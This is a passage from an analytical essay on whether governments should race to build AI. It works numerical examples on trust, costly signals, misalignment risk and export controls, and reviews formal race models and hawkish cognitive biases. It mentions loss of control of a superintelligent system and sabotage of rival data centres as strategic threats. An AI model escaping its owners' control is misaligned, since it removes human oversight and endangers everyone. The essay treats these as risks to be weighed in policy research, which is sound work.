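Such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, which is why Kydd is optimistic, but it narrows as trust falls. If the chance that the other side is honest is one in ten, the stakes in the first round must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times those in the second. A hostile state could pretend to be honest if the stakes were slightly lower, and an honest state would not take the risk if they were slightly higher. By this reasoning, joining the planned American and Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents would probably reveal little about a government's intentions, because a hostile one could join and lose almost nothing.

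Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of honest players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round's stakes were middling. Honest players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation was better evidence of honesty when the stakes were higher. But when players knew that the chance of an honest partner was one in three, honest pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time even after middling first-round stakes, including some at which the model predicts that all of them would cooperate. Some of this wariness may have been sensible, since a player who expects other honest players to hold back has less reason to take a risk on them. Governments have a harder task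 because, unlike these players, they don't know the odds that the other side is honest.

Signals also have to persuade people who may not want to believe them. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who had needed reassurance least, so they drove opinions further apart. This suggests that whether officials change their beliefs after a concession is a better test for bias than whether they favour a hawkish policy. Caution about the stakes cannot explain why an official's estimate of a rival's hostility does not move at all after the rival makes a concession that a hostile state would rarely make.

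It is not obvious what would count as a costly signal about AI. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal benign motives only when offensive and defensive capabilities can be told apart and neither has the advantage. A data centre can serve hospitals or train a model for cyberattacks, so AI seems to fail the first condition. Opening a site to foreign inspectors might count as a costly signal, but it would also expose secrets to a rival that turned out to be hostile. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, offer a model in which states can reassure each other by keeping their public statements cooperative, without any dramatic concession. Most earlier work had dismissed such statements as cheap talk.

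### Forgiveness after mistakes

An error can cause an agreement to collapse even after it has started. Researchers study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in a single round by racing, but both do better over time if both hold back. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that holds back at first and then copies the other side's last move, won a computer tournament that Robert Axelrod ran in 1980.

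Tit-for-tat performs badly with noise, which in game theory means moves that go wrong or that the other side misreads. If two governments both follow tit-for-tat and one mistakes an ordinary data centre for a secret training run, it races in the next round. The other retaliates a round later, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating until another error breaks the pattern. In a later computer tournament with noise, tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while generous strategies, which cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective.

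Forgiving some apparent violations shortens a race that begins by mistake. If each government forgives one in three, the mistake leads to an average of two further retaliations before one side stops. If each forgives only one in ten, the average is nine. But a rival that cheats in every round also escapes punishment a third of the time under the more generous rule, so the best rate of forgiveness depends on how common errors are and how much harm each instance of cheating does.

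Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with contrition. A contrite player that breaks the agreement by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. They found that generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, but that when they had, contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. Contrition would suit a government whose company had exceeded a training limit against orders. It would not help if the rival had misread something innocent, because the accused government would not have broken the agreement.

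This gives a government that suspects a violation a reason to respond in a measured way instead of tearing up the agreement, but no reason to ignore the violation or think it less likely than the evidence suggests.

### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

A hawk can accept all of these results and deny that they apply to AI. Forgiveness works because a cheat can be punished in a later round, and a small first step is safe only if a betrayal at that stage does limited damage. Both conditions might fail with AI, because if self-improving systems gave the leader a permanent lead, one successful deception would decide the contest.

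The example shows how strong this reply is. If the loss from exploitation rises from 90 to 900 and racing provokes an honest rival half the time, the threshold is where 900q = 30 + 20q, or about 3.4%. It would be under 6% even if racing always provoked honest rivals. The hawk also doesn't need to be certain that a lead would be decisive. With a 10% chance that exploitation loses 900 and a 90% chance that it loses 90, the average loss is 171, which lowers the threshold from 43% to about 20%.

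The counter-reply is again that AI know-how leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Besides DeepSeek's quick catch-up, Arbel and Tokson point to Google, which in 2017 published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies can also copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could steal more, since AI models sit in private, networked data centres that are easier to break into than classified nuclear facilities. If knowledge leaks this freely, racing ahead also helps the rival catch up.

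In the earlier example, being exploited for only two years meant a loss of 18. A mutual race now means a loss of 50, so restraint would be better even if the rival were certain to cheat.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge, however, that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because AI developers need the chips that the lithography machines produce. Developers could also limit some of this spread by publishing less and keeping their best models in-house.

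Even a short lead could be enough if the leader can do something irreversible with it. Arbel and Tokson argue that winning for good would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm China, since many of its nuclear systems are not networked. This seems a stronger objection to a permanent lead than the leaks, which have so far involved ordinary progress and are little guide to how fast a self-improving system would pull away. The record makes a permanent lead less likely but does not rule one out, and in the example a 10% chance was enough to halve the threshold.

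The hawk's reply also implies that if a lead could be decisive, an honest rival has good reason to fear one too. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it thought its opponent was about to neutralise its defences. So someone who rates exploitation at 900 should also expect racing to provoke almost any rival. If provocation is certain and the chance of a decisive lead is still 10%, racing loses 50 whatever the rival is like, and the threshold rises from 20% to 29%. If the danger of a pre-emptive war added another 60 to the loss from every mutual race, the threshold would rise to 64%.

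## What misalignment risk does to the case for racing

The example has so far left out misalignment risk, which threatens the winner of a race as much as the loser. Including it means that hostility must be more probable before racing is justified.

### Adding a catastrophe to the example

In the original version, racing loses 10 against either kind of rival, while restraint loses nothing against an honest rival and 90 against a hostile one. This version again leaves out provocation, so an honest rival never races. It adds an AI catastrophe with a loss of 100, and the other losses apply only when no catastrophe happens.

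Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if neither side races, 10% if one side does and 20% if both do. The expected losses are then:

- restraint towards an honest rival: 2% of 100, which is 2
- restraint towards a hostile rival: 10% of 100 plus 90% of 90, which is 91
- racing against an honest rival: 10% of 100 plus 90% of 10, which is 19
- racing against a hostile rival: 20% of 100 plus 80% of 10, which is 28

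A false alarm therefore adds 17 to the loss, and a missed threat adds 63. The threshold probability rises from 11% to about 21% (17 divided by 80). An official who accurately puts the chance of hostility at 20% should now choose restraint, but only narrowly, because its expected loss is 19.8, compared with 20.8 for racing.

Suppose instead that the risks are 2%, 30% and 60%. Restraint then loses 2 against an honest rival and 93 against a hostile one, while racing loses 37 and 64, so racing is better only if the chance that the rival is hostile is above about 55%. If the risks are 2%, 50% and 95%, restraint loses 2 and 95, while racing loses 55 and 95.5, so racing is worse however likely the rival is to be hostile.

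| Risk if neither side, one side or both sides race | Harm added by a false alarm | Harm added by a missed threat | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 2%, 10%, 20% | 17 | 63 | 21% |
| 2%, 30%, 60% | 35 | 29 | 55% |
| 2%, 50%, 95% | 53 | −0.5 | None: restraint is always better |
| 30% in every case | 7 | 56 | 11% |
| 90% in every case | 1 | 8 | 11% |

The bottom two rows show that the threshold rises with added misalignment risk, the part that exists only because one's own side races, and not with total risk. A 90% chance of catastrophe leaves the threshold at 11% if the chance is the same whatever the government does. So a one-in-three chance that AI ends in disaster is a reason against racing only if racing makes the disaster more likely.

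In the example, exploitation is almost as bad as a catastrophe, at 90 against 100. The race model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and treats decisive defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. The paper describes this assumption as probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AIs.

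The threshold depends heavily on the loss assigned to a catastrophe. With risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, it is 32% for a loss of 200 and 68% for a loss of 500. Above a loss of 730, racing is worse even against a rival that is certainly hostile. But the correction does not always favour restraint. In a model where a state can race and still lose, a milder view of defeat makes racing less frightening too. According to the paper, this should matter most when the risk of catastrophe is low.

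Misalignment risk also weakens the hawk's claim that a lead could be decisive. If exploitation causes a loss of 900 and there is no misalignment risk, the threshold is about 1%. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, misalignment risks of 2%, 10% and 20% raise the threshold to about 11%.

### How competition erodes safety

The risks in the example are assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives risk from the choices of competing teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability one minus the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it builds the first AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds it safely,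 where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning but adds risk if it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, it is zero. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry into more firms likewise shifts its resources towards speed.

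No team in this model misjudges anything. But a government's enmity toward a rival depends partly on what it believes the rival would do after winning, and exaggerating that would reduce safety for no good reason.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's take no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if each also knows the other's, it is 42%. Teams that find they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead.

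This result assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck also plays a part, but a smaller one the more decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99.8% when it is 60. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. In the paper's main illustration, states that know each other's capabilities are in more danger than states that know only their own when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that they are in less danger, because discovering a wide gap calms both sides more than discovering a narrow one alarms them.

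Early nuclear research fits the pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk. The United States went on to its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the test. The United States hurried partly because it feared a German bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

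So overrating a rival's strength can add risk even when nobody misjudges its aims. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1950s missile race as another case. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. He never proved the claim, so American officials had to guess. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

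*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which each state can, in every period, deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. A disaster is always worse than losing the race. Even so, when enmity is high and the state that is behind has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already has, it deploys early and takes the risk. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A state that is behind and has little chance of winning waits. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often.

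Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their illustrations, where enmity is low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of it causing a disaster is below about 17%. Just above 17%, the laggard can be deterred from doing so. Lowering the chance from just above 17% to just below it therefore increases the overall danger. Larger improvements still help, and when enmity is high, states may already be deploying everything they have, so any improvement reduces the risk.

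Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply two thresholds for how bad a catastrophe must be before a state stops racing out of self-interest. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses only if a catastrophe is at least about 2.6 times as bad as defeat, with both measured against a safe victory. It will pause while the rival races only if a catastrophe is at least 9.9 times as bad. Values in between produce the Trust situation described earlier. These conditions are harder to meet than the ones in the example, because Roussel and colleagues' states gain supremacy by winning, whereas the government in the example races only to avoid exploitation.

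### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the hawk's assumptions and argue that they count against racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at almost all mental tasks. They think the case for racing must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If the advantage were not decisive, a state could tolerate coming second, and a rival that did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

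Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. The first is war, started by the kind of pre-emptive attack that Arbel and Tokson also fear. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories, using only cyberattacks or a small strike. The racing state could avoid this if the rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project so large is unlikely to stay hidden. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

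The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive lead requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control.

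Even a system that stays under control would give great power to the few people in charge of it. The authors fear that an American project could destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. That danger would increase the loss from racing in the example. If the loss rose from 10 to 30, with misalignment risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, the threshold would rise from 21% to 43%.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to hold back if the other will. Two entries in their payoff table seem to be swapped, but their text makes the intended order clear. In that order, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

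If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one-ninth, so a state should race only if it is at least 89% sure its rival will. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work with imperfect inspections. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, and add that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain.

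This argument doesn't apply to hawks who expect only a modest advantage from winning. But they must then accept that exploitation would do less harm, which also raises the threshold. The claim that a decisive lead brings a high risk of losing control has weaker support. Rapid progress plausibly makes control harder, but Katzke and Futerman offer only theoretical reasons for this. Their trust dilemma also requires both states to fear the dangers more than they want to win. A government confident that it can control its own system might instead face a prisoner's dilemma.

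### If a careless rival would create the danger anyway

Restraint by one country may achieve little if another builds the dangerous system regardless. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A state that cares above all about its own survival will therefore go ahead, and it can do so even if none of its beliefs are mistaken.

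The result depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The 20% then consists of a 2% chance of catastrophe and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. If dominance is only 40% as bad as catastrophe, and catastrophe again counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 9.2 from holding back and 10 from building.

The reply has force even if the rival is not unusually careless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the same two evenly matched states, a pause by both removes the risk, but a pause by one only reduces it from 15% to about 12%, because the state that keeps racing will probably win. Leaders in Stafford and colleagues' model sometimes deploy early for a related reason, to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

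*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, greater catastrophic risk does not deter states but widens the range of conditions in which they rationally deploy a system whose expected value is negative. The state that comes second has no control over the technology, so even a poor chance of controlling it looks better. The same logic applies to the row in the table with a 90% risk in every case, where almost everything is lost either way and the government still races at 11%.

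Other models give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. Low risk sustains a perpetual race, but high risk rules it out. A likely reason for the difference is that these firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, whereas a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway cannot.

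The careless-rival reply applies only to rivals that would race anyway. In the case with risks of 2%, 30% and 60%, if a hostile rival is so careless that the risk is 60% even when it races alone, racing against it adds no misalignment risk. But the threshold falls only from 55% to 52%, because racing against an honest rival still raises the risk from 2% to 30%. A more ambitious version of the reply is that a careful government could overtake the careless one and make everyone safer. If the careful government's entry cut the risk from 60% to 30%, the threshold would fall further, to 37%, which is still far above the original 11%.

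The reply is stronger when a catastrophe is much worse than exploitation. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, with risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, racing is the worse choice against either kind of rival. But if a hostile rival would create the full 20% risk alone, racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival is hostile exceeds 58%.

Officials can therefore also misjudge how careless a rival is. The formal models treat the two sides as equally prudent in the same position, so they don't support the easy assumption that foreign developers are reckless and one's own are careful.

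### Racing now to have time later

Some people who take misalignment seriously would still race at first and slow down later. They argue that a long lead gives a country time to stop and test its systems, which it would not have with a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the idea. When competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

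This is a better reply than the argument that the rival is careless, because a lead also reduces the danger of racing against an honest rival. Suppose the extra time from a lead halves the risk whenever one's own side races, from 30% to 15% if it races alone and from 60% to 30% if both sides race. The threshold then falls from 55% to about 28%.

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model start with their lead, but a government that races has to create one by hurrying, which is the source of the danger. If hurrying adds as much risk as the extra time from the lead later removes, the threshold stays at 55%.

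The lead may also be shorter than expected, because AI know-how leaks. Arbel and Tokson add that the American lead rested largely on computing power, data and capital until OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model, they say, shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate instead of following. A government that counts on having two years for safety work should allow for the possibility of having much less time.

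The leader then has to stop, which will be hard if it does not know how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war also suggests that a rival that sees a long and growing lead might attack before the leader has used it.

A government that is racing to gain time for safety work should be able to say in advance how many months it needs and what it would do with them. Suppose it says twelve, and its own analysts later report a lead of fifteen. If it then slows down, its argument was sincere. If it decides that it needs twenty-four, it should be able to point to something it has learned about the safety work or the rival. If it cannot, either it wanted something other than time or it does not believe its analysts. When a country is already ahead, the lead-time argument supports using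 the lead for safety work at least as much as it supports extending it.

### If the risk is small

The simplest reply is that a catastrophe is very unlikely. An official who thinks the total risk cannot exceed 1% does not need to estimate the added risk separately, because it cannot be larger than the total. With risks of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the threshold is under 12%, barely higher than it would be with no misalignment risk.

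The reply also holds up for somewhat larger risks. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when both sides race, 2.5% when one does and zero when neither does, the threshold is still only 14%. But this again assumes that catastrophe is hardly worse than exploitation. If catastrophe loses 1,000 instead of 100, the same risks put the threshold at 39%. So a hawk can't defend racing just by saying that the probability of catastrophe is low.

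There is no settled estimate of the risk. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that in data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale Roussel and colleagues have in mind. They acknowledge that such numbers are very uncertain. The bigger problem for the argument is that these are opinions about total risk, not about how much risk racing adds. Roussel and colleagues treat the full 15% as added risk by assuming that a pause is perfectly safe. Someone who accepted the 15% but thought that racing contributed one percentage point of it could consistently support racing.

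Underrating misalignment can distort policy as badly as overrating the rival. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states deploy more aggressively once a technology looks safe enough, so a government that wrongly thinks it is safe would also deploy more aggressively. An official who accepts ambiguous signs of hostile intent but dismisses misalignment until it is proven would fail Tetlock's test of equal standards of proof. A researcher who takes every misbehaving model as a warning but wants documentary proof that Beijing would cheat would also fail it.

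### Hindering a rival without hurrying

Misalignment risk is a much weaker argument against export controls than against racing, because export controls slow a rival without speeding up developers at home. Katzke and Futerman draw a related distinction, opposing a race to superintelligence but saying that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without one.

A third option is for the government to restrain its own companies and also impose export controls. If the controls add a loss of 3 but halve the harm from exploitation, from 90 to 45, then with the same risks of 2%, 10% and 20%, the expected loss is about 5 if the rival is honest and 53 if it is hostile. For the official who puts the chance of hostility at 20%, the options compare as follows.

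| Policy | Expected loss at a 20% chance of hostility |
|---|---|
| Restraint alone | 19.8 |
| Racing | 20.8 |
| Restraint with export controls | 14.6 |

With these numbers, restraint with controls is the best policy whenever the chance of hostility is between about 7% and 36%. A hawkish government might therefore be right to distrust and hinder its rival but wrong to race, so evidence of hostility alone is not enough to choose between hawkish policies.

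Controls could still increase misalignment risk by making the rival less careful. For Stafford and colleagues, the most dangerous laggard is behind but capable enough to gamble, and controls might put a rival in that position. In the example, controls would still be worth having if they tripled the risk from a hostile rival racing alone, from 10% to 30%. If a catastrophe lost 1,000, they would do more harm than good against that rival. Stafford and colleagues warn against general rules, since pushing a laggard further behind can make it give up or become desperate, and helping it catch up can calm it or intensify the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models the opposite of export controls, a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only if the gap between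 leader and laggard is within certain limits.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take hindering much further. They think a state that rushes for dominance threatens every other state, because it could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and have the power to overwhelm its rivals. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, through means ranging from covert cyberattacks on training to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

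They oppose trying to win the race outright, but they do not advocate general restraint. They want states to make their own AI chips and use AI in their armed forces, and they doubt that voluntary pauses by companies could stop the race. They also want governments to track advanced chips and protect models from theft, mainly to keep both away from terrorists and small hostile states.

A credible threat of sabotage makes restraint safer. Suppose the government has an even chance of stopping a hostile rival early, which would return the risk of catastrophe to 2% and limit the other harm to 10. The expected loss from restraint against that rival falls from 91 to about 51, and the threshold for racing rises from 21% to 42%. Retaliation would reduce the benefit. If it added 20 to the expected loss, the threshold would be 28%, and if it added 40, the benefit would disappear.

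The scheme also depends on governments being able to tell a rival's bid for dominance from ordinary AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities, and communicating the steps of escalation clearly. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Under their scheme, a government that overestimates its rival's ambitions could attack a data centre that was serving hospitals.

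## What experiments show about suspicion of rivals

The models so far take an official's estimate of the rival as given, but psychologists have studied whether such estimates tend to err towards suspicion. Kahneman and Renshon reviewed the biases that psychologists had described over several decades and found that almost all of them favoured hawks, so they expect hawkish arguments to persuade leaders more than they should.

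Kahneman and Renshon first made the claim in a magazine essay, *Why Hawks Win* (2007), where they described a bias towards hawkish beliefs as "built into the fabric of the human mind". Two years later they were more careful. They had found no deep reason for the pattern, did not claim that it always held, and said they could claim only that it was intriguing. In Hodder's *Willing to War* (2007), Renshon also says that he does not consider biases the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

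### The seven biases

Kahneman and Renshon were writing about war and peace talks, so the AI examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Bias | What people tend to do | How it could affect AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Overrate their own abilities, control and prospects | A government overrates its chance of winning a race |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain other people's conduct by character and neglect their circumstances | A Chinese data centre looks like proof of ambition, even if American export controls prompted it |
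| Illusion of transparency | Think their own intentions are more obvious than they are | A government sees no need to reassure its rival |
| Loss aversion | Feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain | Both governments reject an equal slowdown |
| Risk seeking in losses | Gamble to avoid a certain loss | A government that is falling behind cuts safety work |
| Pseudo-certainty | Neglect the chance that a situation will never arise | Officials plan as if a hostile rival were sure to win unless they race |
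| Reactive devaluation | Think less of a proposal because a rival made it | Washington rejects terms from Beijing that it would accept from London |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict. In a classic study of the attribution error, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought. They treated the essays as a sign of the writers' opinions almost as much when they knew the writers had been assigned a side as when they thought the writers had chosen it.

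In interviews, political activists in five Middle Eastern countries attributed an adversary's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to its circumstances. An official who reasoned this way would treat a secret Chinese training run as proof of China's aims and a Chinese safety rule as a response to pressure, so nothing China did could lower the official's estimate of its hostility.

Thinking more about other people's motives does not always improve judgment. In one experiment, some participants spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives and strategies before playing a computer game. They were more likely to be suspicious of their partners, and the exercise made them more confident in their mistaken judgments. Renshon told Hodder of another experiment in which making people more aware of the attribution error made it worse. These results count against the idea that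 governments should judge rivals well because they have months to think. They do not refute it, because imagining someone's motives for a few minutes is very different from collecting evidence for months.

Two of the seven biases, loss aversion and risk seeking in losses, concern how people value outcomes rather than what they believe about a rival. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12 on average, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. Suppose a proposed agreement requires the United States and China to each give up six months of AI progress, and each feels its own loss twice as strongly as the rival's. To each, the agreement would feel like giving up twelve months to get six. Both could reject it even if each judged the other's intentions perfectly.

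In the main example of risk seeking, a large majority prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the expected loss is the same. A government that expected to fall behind in AI might likewise gamble on a hastily built system. Both sides can feel that they are losing at the same time, because people get used to gains faster than to losses. American officials may regard their country's lead as normal, while Chinese officials still want back the chips they could buy before October 2022.

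Positive illusions affect estimates of strength more directly than estimates of intentions. In a wargame that Kahneman and Renshon cite, paid volunteers led fictional countries and could choose whether to fight. Before playing, most ranked themselves too high against the other players. Those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, though this link was statistically significant only for men. Through such overconfidence, an official can underrate a rival's strength even while overrating its hostility.

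An observer can sometimes detect overconfidence before anyone knows who will win. If American officials gave their country a 70% chance of leading in AI in 2030 and Chinese officials gave theirs a 60% chance, at least one side would have to be wrong, because the chances add up to 130%. The same check does not work for beliefs about a rival's hostility, because both governments can be hostile.

Kahneman and Renshon judge hostility by the standard of a hypothetical objective observer. Readers have to decide what that observer would conclude, and those who already distrust China will probably imagine one who agrees with them. The experiments show that people make certain kinds of error, but not how far any official's estimate of China is from the truth.

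### "If China gets there first"

The pseudo-certainty effect fits a common argument about AI especially well. In the original experiment, people considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second. Before the game started, they had to choose what they would get if they reached the second stage, either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Most of them (74%) chose the sure $30.

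A simpler version offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Only 42% chose the $30, though the prizes and overall odds were the same as before, since 80% of 25% is 20%. In both versions, the $30 option was worth $7.50 on average and the $45 option $9. The two-stage version made the $30 look certain, although the player had only a one-in-four chance of reaching the second stage.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over returning the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be a great advantage in another war. But it would help only if war came, and returning it might make war less likely. Israel gave it up under the Camp David Accords of 1978. Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace with Egypt since then as a strong sign that the hawks were wrong, though one good outcome does not prove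 that the risk was small.

"If China gets there first, we will have lost" has the same structure. For an AI slowdown to end that way, China must cheat, catch up before anyone notices, and keep its lead. If China has a 20% chance of cheating and each later step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 5%. If that outcome is a loss of 90 and any other is no loss, restraint has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 10 for racing in the simplest version of the example. An official who starts from China's victory instead compares a loss of 90 with a loss of 10 and chooses to race.

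This official might correctly estimate a 20% chance that China will cheat and then leave that figure out of the decision. Checking the official's calibration would not expose this mistake, because the belief itself would be unbiased. A better test would be to present the same choice twice, once in stages and once as a single 5% risk, and compare the answers.

The official may also overlook that racing changes the earlier stages, because an honest rival may respond by racing too. But the argument can be sound. If China's victory would mean a loss of 900, restraint has an expected loss of 45 even if the chance of that victory is only 5%, and racing is better.

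Doves can make the same mistake. It may be true that everyone will be safer if both sides keep the agreement, but that is not evidence of how likely both sides are to keep it.

### Biases that favour cooperation

Some of the habits on Kahneman and Renshon's list could make a government too trusting. People tend to think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others, and to predict what they would like to happen. A government that badly wants an agreement may therefore expect its rival to keep it. The illusion of control could have a similar effect if a leader thinks the rival's good behaviour depends mainly on the leader's own negotiating skill. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders can be too optimistic about reaching a peaceful settlement, and that the effect of optimism is less clear when a situation could still lead to either conflict or agreement.

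Loss aversion can also protect cooperation once it exists. When Harvard University added new health plans, existing employees tended to keep the plan they had, whatever the advantages of the new ones, while new employees chose freely among the plans. Governments that had been in an AI agreement for ten years might similarly see leaving as a loss of its benefits. The bias that made the agreement hard to reach would then help it last, perhaps even after one side had good reason to leave.

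Research on lying provides more direct evidence of misplaced trust. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The judges accepted 61% of true statements but recognised only 47% of lies. A government with this tendency would be more likely to miss a secret training run than to imagine one. However, most of the judges were assessing strangers they had no quarrel with, and they might have trusted a known adversary less.

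To find out whether biases make people too suspicious or too trusting overall, researchers have to compare complete judgments with the facts, as Jeffrey Friedman has done with security officials. Counting the biases is not enough, because seven weak biases towards suspicion could have less effect than one strong bias towards trust, and a bias that is strong in a laboratory may rarely affect a government.

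### Whether groups correct the errors

Governments usually make decisions in groups, and deciding in groups might cancel out individual errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested this in three large experiments, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They looked at reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses, and the intentionality bias, which here means a tendency to see a rival's harmful acts as deliberate.

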